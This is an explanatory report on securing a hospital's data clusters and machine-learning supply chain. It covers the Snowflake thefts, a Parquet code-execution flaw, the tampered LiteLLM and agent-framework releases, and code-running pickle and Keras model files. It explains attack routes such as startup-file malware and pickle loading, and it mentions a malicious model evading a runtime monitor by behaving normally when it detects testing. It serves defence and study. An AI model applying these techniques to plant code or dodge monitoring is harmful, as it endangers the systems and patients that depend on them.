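A login protects a cluster only if attackers cannot guess or obtain the passwords. In 2024 criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company whose online service stores and analyses large data collections for other firms. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Breach Exposes 165 Customers' Data in Ongoing Extortion Campaign* (2024) reported that as many as 165 customers were potentially exposed, and that the thieves offered data for sale and tried to extort the owners. This Week Health's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, a summary of the investigation by the security company Mandiant, reports hundreds of affected organisations. The figures may differ because the two articles use different definitions of "affected".

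The attackers logged in with customers' passwords and did not break into Snowflake's own systems. Many of the passwords had come from infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords from an infected computer. The accounts had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, and some passwords had not been changed for years. Encrypting the stored tables does not stop this kind of attack, because the service decrypts them for anyone who logs in with a valid account. Like Ray's makers, Snowflake had left an important protection for its customers to set up, and many had not done so.

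An outsider may also get code into a cluster through the data. The Parquet file format stores a table column by column, so a job that needs only the lactate values can skip the rest. On 1 April 2025, Wu (2025) announced in *CVE-2025-30065* that a Java module for reading Parquet files let attackers run code of their choice. The flaw affected all versions up to 1.15.0 and received the maximum severity score of 10.

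F5 Labs, the research group of a network security company, examined the flaw and found it much less useful to attackers than the score suggests. A Parquet file can carry a description of its contents in another format, Avro. The module let this description name almost any class (a building block of a Java program) already on the machine, and created an object of that class from one piece of text. An attacker therefore needs a class that does something harmful when an object is created this way. F5's harmless test file names a class for editing documents, which treats the text as a web address and contacts it. This proves that the flaw is real, but contacting an address gives an attacker far less than control of a cluster.

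The two assessments are compatible. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025), the official record, states that the score assumes a system that accepts files from the internet and runs with high privileges. CISA's May 2025 note in the same record mentions demonstration code but no attacks. A hospital that ranked its repairs by score alone would have put this flaw ahead of Ray's missing login in the week of the announcement, although attackers were exploiting the missing login.

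The first patch was also incomplete. Version 1.15.1 restricted the classes that a file could name, but the default list of permitted classes still included dangerous ones, according to Apache's *CVE-2025-46762*. Version 1.15.2 closed this gap, which affected only programs that read the files in two modes. Systems that received only the first patch may have remained vulnerable.

### Volume, speed, variety and the number of sources

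Large volume mainly makes records harder to inspect. The 800 monitors produce about 52 billion readings a day, so people can check only samples. If someone has altered 50 rows in a training table of one million, a random check of 1,000 rows has a 5% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, staff would have to check almost 60,000 rows. If the table were ten times as large, with the same 50 altered rows, they would have to check almost 600,000. Programs can check every row, but at this volume even rare kinds of false alarm occur every day.

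Volume also makes it harder to delete copies. Hadoop normally keeps three copies of each block, and a patient's lactate value may appear in the raw files, the cleaned files, the training table and a backup. If each of these is stored three times, there are twelve copies, not counting any tables exported to laptops. Big Data systems also tend to store records in large files that are not edited once written, so deleting one patient's records can mean rewriting files that contain thousands of other patients' records. One solution is to encrypt each patient's records with a separate key and delete that key to erase them. This makes all encrypted copies unreadable at once, but not the copies that a job has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

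Fast processing leaves less time for checks before someone acts on the data. If the sepsis scores have to be ready every five minutes, a thorough comparison of today's lactate values with those of the past month may have to run afterwards, when a false score has already reached the nurse. The need for speed also makes it hard to keep data encrypted during computation. Engineers can encrypt stored files and network connections with little slowdown, but an ordinary processor has to work on readable values in memory. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, is far too slow for most jobs on this scale.

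Variety weakens access rules that apply to individual fields. A rule that hides the column "HIV result" from researchers works only if every laboratory uses that name. The four hospitals' laboratories use different names, so a rule written for one leaves the results of the other three visible. The diagnosis may also appear in the text of nurses' notes, where the column rule does not apply. By combining permitted fields such as date of birth, postcode and admission date, researchers may also identify a patient whose name they cannot see.

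Provenance, the record of where data came from and how they were changed, is harder to keep when there are many data sources. One row of the training table may combine readings from three waveforms with results from two laboratories, after a dozen steps of conversion, averaging and merging. If a laboratory discovers that a faulty device gave wrong values for a week, the engineers have to trace those values through every later step. If one program writes averages without recording which readings went into them, the engineers cannot trace the values any further and have to discard or recompute everything after that point. They cannot trace falsified records past that point either.

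Each additional source is also another way for a malicious file to arrive. F5 Labs describes a scenario in which an attacker publishes a manipulated Parquet file as a free data set and waits for engineers to download it, and therefore advises against processing Parquet files from outside. A network that receives files from four laboratories and several research partners can hardly follow this advice literally. It can convert incoming files on a separate machine that has no access to patient records, although this adds a step and some delay.

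### Cluster defences and their costs

**Authentication between machines.** Giving each machine its own certificate is more secure than having them all share one token. A certificate is a digital identity card that the machine presents for every connection. In a system called mutual TLS, both machines check each other's certificates and encrypt the connection. If someone steals one certificate, engineers can block that machine without replacing the secret on all the others. However, they have to issue and renew the certificates, and an expired one can stop a job. Automation reduces this work. For example, Red Hat sells a platform that sets up mutual TLS and network isolation for every new Ray cluster.

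People should need a second factor to log in, which would probably have stopped most of the Snowflake thefts. Scheduled programs cannot enter a code from a phone, so they need credentials that expire soon after they are issued.

**Network separation.** A firewall that blocks internet access to the job interface is cheap and would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns. Saglam points out that every machine inside the firewall is in effect authorised to submit jobs, so he recommends including as few machines as possible. Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster, so its documentation recommends separate clusters for jobs that need protection from one another.

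Separating the clusters requires more machines. Suppose that research jobs need 60 machines at night and few during the day, while patient scoring needs 20 during the day and few at night. A shared cluster could manage with little more than 60 machines, but two separate ones need 80. For a hospital, the extra machines seem justified, because separation would prevent a researcher's faulty or compromised job from overwriting the model that triggers the alarms.

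A database program can check each query and leave out the columns that the user may not see. This fails if the user can also submit a job that opens the underlying file directly, since the job then reads the whole table. The restriction therefore has to apply to the file itself, which the Parquet format supports by encrypting individual columns with different keys. Someone then has to decide who may read each column, including any new column created when a laboratory adds a test.

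**Keys outside the cluster.** A separate key service should hold the keys. It can check who is asking, record each request and refuse unusual ones. A thief who copies the cluster's disks then gets only encrypted files. A malicious job running under a valid identity can still request keys, although an unusually large number of requests may expose it. The connection to the service also needs protection. In one of its Parquet advisories, Apache tells developers who write their own connection to validate the service's address and use authentication. The main drawback is that the cluster then depends on the key service. If the service fails, no new job can read the data, and the hospital may lose its alarms even if every machine in the cluster is working.

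With **confidential computing**, the processor encrypts a program's memory so that neither the machine's owner nor an intruder who controls its operating system can read it. The hardware also signs a statement of which software it has started, and the key service can refuse to release a key if the statement does not match the expected version. This is mainly useful for organisations such as a hospital that processes records on a cloud company's machines and does not want to rely on that company's staff.

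*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of language models on the same computer with and without this protection. With the protection on, the computer produced about 1 to 3% fewer results per second when it was well configured, and 30 to 40% fewer with standard software settings. To do the same work, the hospital would need up to about 3% more machines with a good configuration, but 43 to 67% more with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests that it benefits from low figures, but the paper also reports the high ones.

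*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers from an older type of processor took about 21% longer with a smaller language model and 27 to 30% longer with a larger one. These figures measure waiting time rather than output per second, so the two papers do not contradict each other, and a hospital should not average their results.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay for each operation that involves the main processor and to the encryption of traffic between graphics processors. A fixed delay of $a$ adds only $a/b$ per case when the computer handles $b$ cases together. The sepsis model benefits from this because it can score all 800 patients in one batch every five minutes, and a two-second calculation that takes 30% longer still finishes in time. Neither paper includes measurements of cleaning 38 terabytes of waveforms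 on Spark, where machines exchange large amounts of data, and the slowdown there could be quite different.

Confidential computing would not have prevented the attacks on Ray, because a job submitted through an open interface runs inside the protected memory with everything else. A malicious package that an engineer installs for a legitimate job also runs there, and requiring a login would not prevent that either.

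## Flawed libraries and tampered software releases

The hospital's engineers write only a small part of the code that trains and runs the sepsis model. Most of it comes from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that an installer downloads from public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). A package normally runs with the same access rights as the engineers' own code, so it can read whatever that code can read. A package may endanger the hospital because its developers made a mistake or because someone tampered with a release.

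### How a dozen packages become hundreds

Suppose the engineers choose 12 packages as the project's direct dependencies. Each lists the other packages it needs, those packages have lists too, and the installer follows the lists until nothing is missing. If each of the 12 brings in 8 others, and each of those brings in 2 more, the project ends up with 12 + 96 + 192 = 300 packages. The figures are invented and real lists overlap, but the engineers will have chosen only a small fraction of the packages they run.

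Many lists accept a range of versions, such as "2.0 or later", and the installer normally takes the newest one that fits. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next, even if nobody at the hospital changed anything.

LiteLLM, for example, is often installed as a dependency of other packages. It is a gateway that passes a program's requests to language models from different companies, and it usually holds the access keys for all of them. SOCRadar (2026) names several packages that can install it, including MLflow, which engineers use to track training runs and finished models. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point warned that LiteLLM can be running where nobody deliberately installed it.

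### Native code and flaws in model software

Engineers usually write model code in Python, which is convenient but slow. The heavy arithmetic therefore runs in native code, which developers write in languages such as C++ and compile into processor instructions. Python checks that a position lies inside a list before using it, but C++ often leaves this check to the programmer. If the check is missing and an input makes a program write an 801st score into memory reserved for 800, the extra value overwrites whatever is stored next in memory. This may crash the program or let an attacker who chooses the value carefully take control of it.

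In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) examined 854 machine learning projects. The most frequent problems were denial of service (an input that stops the program), missing checks on inputs, and writing past the end of reserved memory. Vulnerabilities were most prominent in projects such as the model library TensorFlow, the image library OpenCV and the arithmetic library NumPy, though such rankings partly reflect how many people search a project for flaws. The dependencies behind the most severe cases also included general software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts network connections.

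Flaws can arise from the way two packages work together. vLLM, a program for serving language models, accepted tables of numbers from users and relied on PyTorch, the library beneath it, to check the positions in them. PyTorch had turned this check off by default, so a malformed table could make vLLM write outside its memory (CVE-2025-62164). Another vLLM flaw, published in early 2026 (CVE-2026-22778), combined an error message that revealed a memory address with a memory error in a video decoder that came with OpenCV, which vLLM uses to read videos.

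In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a similar combination of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of an internal memory area, and another function then let the sender read and write there (CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws). MLflow did not properly check a user-supplied file path, which could let someone without a login run code on the server (CVE-2025-11201).

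LiteLLM had at least six vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in 2026, mostly of kinds long known from websites. LiteLLM reports that one, in the code that checks users' keys, could pass text from a request to the database as a command. Check Point found two of the vulnerabilities. One let a user with the lowest access rights take over the gateway, and the other could send the keys for outside language models to an attacker's server. The conditions for exploiting the vulnerabilities differ a great deal. One login bypass that LiteLLM rated critical affected only operators who had turned on an optional login method.

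### The LiteLLM release of March 2026

Between March and November 2026, attackers published tampered releases of LiteLLM twice and of a Microsoft package once. The attacks began with Trivy, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua Security, replaced its passwords and access tokens after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the attackers may have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy.

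LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy in its build system, the machines that automatically test, package and publish its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in this system: all steps shared one environment, the publishing passwords were stored there as long-lived secrets, and Trivy was not pinned to a specific version. A tampered version of Trivy could therefore read the passwords. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that the installation script always fetched the newest version of Trivy without checking its fingerprint.

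The exact route is less certain than most accounts suggest. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean Trivy version in every run. The tampered version may have come through another download channel or a developer's computer. A single security test in LiteLLM's build system had access to more than 230 secrets, which explains how one malicious program could do so much damage.

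On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. Both versions contained code that collected passwords and keys. The versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

In the first version, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In the second, it also ran on machines where no program used LiteLLM. Python lets packages adjust settings through startup files in its package folder, and it runs certain lines in these files each time it starts. An installed package can add such a file, and the code in it then runs whenever any Python program starts in that environment, including the sepsis scoring program.

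A mistake in the malicious code led to the attack's discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the code started a new Python process, which triggered the startup file again, which started another process. A researcher's computer ran out of memory, and he looked for the cause. The attackers had taken over a LiteLLM founder's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and used it to close the public warning about an hour after it appeared. Boost Security counted 334 comments under the warning, of which 293 were stock phrases, such as thanks for the help, from accounts the attackers had probably hijacked.

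In August, data from the attack became available to researchers. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) gives estimates of the attack's extent from two security companies. Hudson Rock analysed 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500 and stressed that exposure did not mean a confirmed break-in. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, CloudSEK also said that its figures were reconstructed and needed independent checking.

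The agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because CloudSEK's separate dataset was almost the same size, at about 434,000 files, and both may be copies of one archive. The number could also be too high, because some organisations own several domains, or too low, because many files contain keys without any sign of their owner. SOCRadar says the exposure began before the 40-minute window. The tampered Trivy carried the same kind of malicious code, so some of the files may come from Trivy's users rather than LiteLLM's.

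### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate code store for releases, signed container images (packages containing a program and everything it needs to run) and publishing without long-lived passwords. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to a single office laptop could publish.

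The second attack went around these defences. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the master key to an experimental service into a public code store. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the service and found a GitHub token there. It belonged to an owner of the whole project and gave access to all its code.
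3. With this access, the attacker ran jobs in the build system that collected secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own build system built, signed and published the tampered version 1.107.0. Early reports, including IT-Administrator's, traced the stolen tokens to log files. LiteLLM later said some of its first statements had been inaccurate or incomplete.

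According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the compromised version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images delivered it until 14:20. The attackers again used Python's startup files, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. About four and a half hours after stealing cloud keys, the attackers began testing which language models the keys let them use at the victims' expense.

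Wiz reported approximately 49,000 downloads of the tampered version of LiteLLM. Downloads don't measure the number of victims, because automatic scanners download packages too and one organisation may download the same version hundreds of times. LiteLLM usually has about 23 million downloads a week, which would mean about 230,000 while the tampered version was available. Perhaps four-fifths of those downloads were of an older version, probably because users had specified it, although traffic also varies with the time of day.

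### Microsoft's agent-framework package

On 17 November 2026 attackers published a tampered version of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), version 1.26.1 installed the genuine previous version alongside the malicious code, so the framework kept working while the code stole passwords from a startup file. PyPI blocked that version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attackers uploaded version 1.26.2, which stayed online for about eight minutes.

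Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers gained access, but blocking the first version clearly did not end that access. TechRadar used the package's average traffic to estimate about 150 downloads. Applying the same average to both versions gives closer to 190, still tiny compared with LiteLLM's number.

### The chance of a bad release

The formula for leaks of Ray's shared token also applies to packages. If a project has $n$ packages, and each independently has a probability $p$ of a bad release within a year, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$:

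| Packages | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

No reliable measurement of $p$ exists, and it surely differs between packages, because attackers have more to gain from LiteLLM, which holds valuable keys, than from a package that formats dates. But if $p$ were 0.1% for each package, the hospital's 300 packages would give it roughly a one-in-four chance every year.

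A bad release harms the hospital only if the hospital installs it. Suppose each bad release stays online for 40 minutes and the hospital installs the newest versions once a day. It then installs a given bad release with probability $q$ = 40/1,440, or 2.8%. Replacing $p$ with $pq$ reduces the yearly chance for 300 packages from 26% to 0.8%. If an automatic job reinstalls everything every hour, $q$ is 67% and the yearly chance is 18%. Frequent automatic builds therefore account for much of the risk.

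The assumption of independence fails because one theft often leads to the next. TeamPCP moved from Trivy to other projects within days. According to LiteLLM, a single campaign in May 2026 published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. For the same $p$, linked thefts make a bad release less likely in a given year but much more harmful when one occurs. For example, if the 300 packages belong to 30 publishers with ten each, and a thief who reaches a publisher tampers with all ten, the yearly chance of at least one bad release is only 3%, but the hospital would then have ten bad packages at once.

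### Testing the defences against the three attacks

Users can apply the first three defences in this table, while the other three depend on the package's developers.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with hashes | Protects users who had fixed an older version | Same | Same |
| One-day delay before updating | Protects | Protects | Protects |
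| Component list | Helps find affected machines | Same | Same |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Missing; would have removed the stolen publishing password | In use, but the attacker controlled the build system | Unknown |
| Signing | Not yet in use | The tampered release carried a valid signature | Unknown |
| Separate build machines | Missing; would have kept the scanner away from publishing secrets | In use, but the owner's token gave access across them | Unknown |

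Engineers can record the exact version and hash of all 300 packages, and the installer then rejects anything else. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its official container image was not affected by the March attack because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

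A version label alone offers less protection than a hash, because whoever controls a project can sometimes attach the label to different code. In March, the attackers changed 75 of the 76 version labels of a Trivy add-on in this way. In October, labels such as "latest" pointed to a bad LiteLLM image for more than two hours. A hash doesn't help engineers who record it while the bad version is online, because checking it only reveals later changes to the file.

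**Delayed updates.** An installer can ignore every release that is less than, say, a day old. This would have kept out all the tampered versions in the three attacks, which lasted between 8 minutes and about two and a half hours. Malware can be found even if every user waits, because security companies scan new packages as they appear. Several of them spotted the bad October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), although the March discovery depended on one affected user. Quieter malware can outlast a short delay. In 2024, a backdoor in the compression program XZ Utils went unnoticed for about five weeks.

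**Component lists.** A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every package and version in a system, including those installed indirectly by other packages. It does not prevent attacks, but with one the hospital could have found out within minutes on 21 October whether any of its programs contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. This is hard to find out by asking engineers, who may not know about a package they did not choose.

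Such lists usually describe finished software. A temporary build machine that installed the bad version and was deleted ten minutes later may not appear on any list, even though the thieves still have its passwords. The hospital therefore also needs to keep installation logs and know which secrets each machine could read. Stolen passwords still work after the package is removed, so engineers have to replace all of them.

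**Short-lived publishing credentials.** PyPI can recognise a project's build system and give it a credential that expires after a few minutes, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal. This would have blocked the direct uploads of March, unless the attackers had also taken over the build system. By October they had taken it over, and it obtained the credential for them. The tampered Microsoft version 1.26.2 also tried to request such temporary credentials from the machines it ran on.

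LiteLLM had switched to short-lived credentials for the last step of its release process, but an owner's token with full rights was still stored in an experimental service. The order of repairs matters here, because revoking one exposed key in May would have closed the route the attacker used, with almost no effort.

**Signing.** A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. If LiteLLM had already been signing its releases in March, users who required signatures could have rejected that month's uploads. In October the official system signed the tampered files, so the signature was genuine. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, and it now ties signatures to the identity of the build system. This leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the build system still gets a valid signature.

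A record of where the code came from would have been more useful in October. The build records for the container image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". Few people would notice the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the two names would have rejected the release.

Running the scanner and the publishing step on separate build machines prevents a tampered scanner from reading the publishing secrets. This was probably the most valuable repair after March. The separation fails when one person's account can change the instructions for every machine, as the owner's account could in October.

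A separate organisation could also rebuild each release from the public source code and compare the result with the published package. The October malware was in the package but not in the official source on GitHub, so the two would have differed. This check works only if two machines produce exactly the same file from the same source, which takes considerable work to achieve for packages with a lot of native code.

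### Updating late and patching fast

Delaying updates protects users from bad releases but leaves them with known flaws for longer. Attackers exploit some flaws within hours or days, as they did with React2Shell. A hospital that waited two weeks before every update would therefore avoid most tampered releases but remain exposed to many attacks on known flaws.

The conflict is smaller for short delays. A one-day wait would have been enough in all three cases, so a second week protects only against malware that stays hidden for that long. The hospital could wait a few days for ordinary updates and make an exception for patches that close a serious flaw in a service outsiders can reach. Attackers can call a malicious version a security update, so the exception should require an independent notice of the flaw in addition to the developer's release notes. Engineers can install the patch first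 on a machine without patient data or passwords. If the service can do without outside connections for a day, they can block those connections with a firewall rule and wait that day at little risk.

The pressure to patch quickly also affects developers. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM had widened its release rights in October so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker then used the wider rights to approve the malicious version.

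LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an exploit. Organisations with access to the private releases would gain time to patch. Everyone else would run the flawed version for longer without knowing about the flaw, and would receive the patch at the same time as attackers. A private release could also leak, which becomes more likely as more organisations receive it.

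## Model files that can run code

In some formats, a model file contains instructions that the computer carries out as soon as a program opens the file. The hospital's engineers downloaded a model that turns nurses' notes into numbers, so they might run a stranger's code even if they keep all 300 packages at fixed versions.

### What a model file contains

A working model needs weights and a structure. The weights are the numbers found in training, written as $\theta$ in the formula for the sepsis model. The structure determines how the program combines the weights with an input, for example the number of layers of calculation and their order. Some models also need their own code for a step that the standard libraries lack, such as expanding the abbreviations in nurses' notes.

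*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-contained files, which restore the whole model with one command, from files that hold only part of it, usually the weights. With a weights-only file, the engineer has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. Self-contained files are more convenient, but loading one requires the library to build program objects from contents written by a stranger.

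### How pickle loads a file

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions for rebuilding the object, and a program has to carry them out to turn the file back into a live object (deserialisation). Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how the reader does this with a stack, a pile of intermediate results:

1. Simple instructions put numbers, text or empty lists on the stack.
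2. Other instructions name a function or a class. The reader fetches it from the software on the machine and puts it on the stack too.
3. A further instruction calls the function with values from the stack and puts the result there.
4. At the end, the reader gives the program the object on top of the stack as the finished model.

Steps 2 and 3 have a legitimate use. If a model keeps its weights in a separate file, for instance, the pickle file can name the library function that reads them. But the pickle reader accepts almost any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker who names such a function can run commands with the access rights of the person who opened the file. The commands run before the program receives the model, so checking the model afterwards can't prevent the attack. The model may also work perfectly, which gives the engineers no reason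 to suspect the file.

People have warned publicly since 2011 that pickle files can run code when loaded. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

### What other formats rule out

| Format | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Nothing | Any code, during loading |
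| Pickle with PyTorch's restricted loading | Functions outside a short list | Code for the structure, which comes separately |
| Keras archive in safe mode | Python code stored in the file | Misuse of functions already on the machine, if Keras's checks have gaps |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The need for the original Python code | File and network access through the computation graph |
| ONNX | Operations outside a limited set | Extensions from outside libraries |
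| safetensors | Code in the file | Code for the structure, which comes separately |

**PyTorch** still uses pickle, but since version 2.6 its loader has by default refused any function not on a short list. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 popular collections of model files on Hugging Face that offered only pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), restricted loading refused at least one model, often because the model used functions from well-known libraries. The developers of Flair, a text analysis library, therefore switched off the restriction for their own models. Engineers who use Flair's normal loading command lose PyTorch's protection without choosing to.

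A **Keras** archive describes the model's structure in JSON, a text format for structured data. It can also contain Lambda layers, which can carry any Python code the developer chooses. Safe mode, which is on by default, blocks that code.

**SavedModel** stores a computation graph, a network of operations in which each result feeds the next. Most operations are arithmetic, but some TensorFlow operations can read or write files or contact other machines. An attacker can add these to the graph so that they run when the model makes a prediction. A check that ends once the file has loaded would miss them. In one demonstration, a model read a private login key and sent it to a remote server.

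A **safetensors** file, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, contains tables of numbers, which are the model's weights, and a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes them. It contains no executable code. The file doesn't include the model's structure, which many developers supply as a Python program alongside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found, on five platforms, about 45,000 collections that run code during loading. The weights can also contain a learned backdoor, which no file scanner can detect.

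### Flaws in the safer formats

Digregorio and colleagues examined five machine learning libraries and five model hubs, the websites that distribute models. They also studied the source code of Keras and of Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, and found six previously unknown flaws. Each flaw let an attacker run code of their choice when a user loaded a model file.

In the first flaw, the JSON description of a Keras model could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it. The developers then restricted imports mainly to Keras's own modules, but the researchers found functions inside Keras that a model file could use to turn off safe mode and then load a second model. A third flaw was easier to exploit because Keras ignored the safe mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

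Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar object types before it loads them. In two of its flaws, the program showed the user one part of the description but acted on another. In the third, a Skops function that documents models silently switched to an unsafe pickle-based loader if the file was not a ZIP archive. The developers of both programs have fixed these flaws. JSON cannot execute anything by itself, but it offers little protection if the library calls whatever is named in the text.

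The researchers also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running four short loading scripts. For Keras, the average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. Some extra confidence is reasonable, since safe mode blocks one route of attack. However, more than 90% of the participants from outside cybersecurity had no concern about code execution once safe mode was on, even though the three Keras flaws were a reason for concern.

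For PyTorch, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although its restriction is tighter. The names may have contributed, because "safe mode" suggests more protection than "weights only". The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and personal contact, so the percentages may not hold for engineers in general.

### Scanning by model hubs

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented that it scans uploaded models. It combines several scanners and shows the most severe result as the final label. With its permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration attack for each of their six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because one scanner did not finish.

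Both files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, although Hugging Face had introduced it. Two harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, even though the layer did nothing. The pickle scanner recognised a malicious file when its name ended in ".pkl" but not when the same file's name ended in ".skops". The test was too small to give an error rate, but it shows that "Safe" can mean that no scanner could read the file.

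### Observing a model while it runs

A later paper by the same group, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), presents MOAT. This method records what a model does to the computer while it loads and makes predictions, and does not interpret the model file. A program must send the operating system a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or contact another machine. MOAT compares these calls with a list of expected actions.

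To draw up the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Each combination of library and phase, such as loading in PyTorch, needed only 4 to 21 entries. Short lists work because models in the same library mostly make the same requests. A model that contacts a server while loading from a local file therefore stands out. Such short lists would not work for software in general, because programs such as text editors and web browsers do very different things.

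MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including malicious TensorFlow graphs and a Keras flaw that was not yet public. The researchers then used it to load 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody checked the other 77,951, so it is unclear how many malicious files MOAT missed. The researchers also left out about 10,800 files that needed additional software. Because they observed only the loading phase, they would have missed any attack that starts with the first prediction.

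They compared MOAT with other tools on 254 harmless and 80 malicious pickle models, using almost the same labels as Kellas and colleagues:

| Tool | How it decides | Harmless models rejected | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for known dangerous patterns | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Permits a short list of functions | 37.8% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permits functions from trusted libraries | 37.8% | 0% |
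| PickleBall | Derives a list from each library's source code | 20.5% | 0% |
| MOAT | Observes system calls | 0% | 26.2% |

The 26.2% corresponds to 21 models. The MOAT paper counts them as harmless because they do no damage to the computer (18 of them only print a message or do something similar), and on that count MOAT makes no errors. This is fair if the aim is to detect damage, but a hospital would probably still want to reject a model with hidden code, whatever the code does. PyTorch's restricted loading has a high rejection rate, but it was designed for weights, and many of the test files contain complete models.

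Even a low rate of false alarms causes problems when malicious files are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all files is malicious, and a scanner misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the probability that a flagged file is malicious is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With 23 malicious files in 77,974 and ModelScan's error rates, about 0.4% of alarms would be real attacks, or roughly one in 235. The true figure could be quite different, because the test models may not resemble an average upload. But engineers who get 234 false alarms for every real one will soon stop reading the alarms.

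A malicious model could evade MOAT by behaving normally whenever it detects a test environment, or until a certain date. The researchers built in no defence against this, though they know of no model in circulation that does it.

### Flagged models in other software

A warning on a hub helps only if the people who use the model see it and act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) at 21,313 places in 5,040 projects. They also found 185 software packages from projects that referred to flagged models, 1,239 web applications that referred to flagged models, and 419 models that other people had developed from flagged ones.

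One of the flagged models classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Others had built 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

These numbers measure exposure, not successful attacks. A flagged model may be harmless, as the Lambda layers showed, and a model's name in the code does not prove that anyone loads it. The most common name belonged to a small model that Hugging Face provides for testing.

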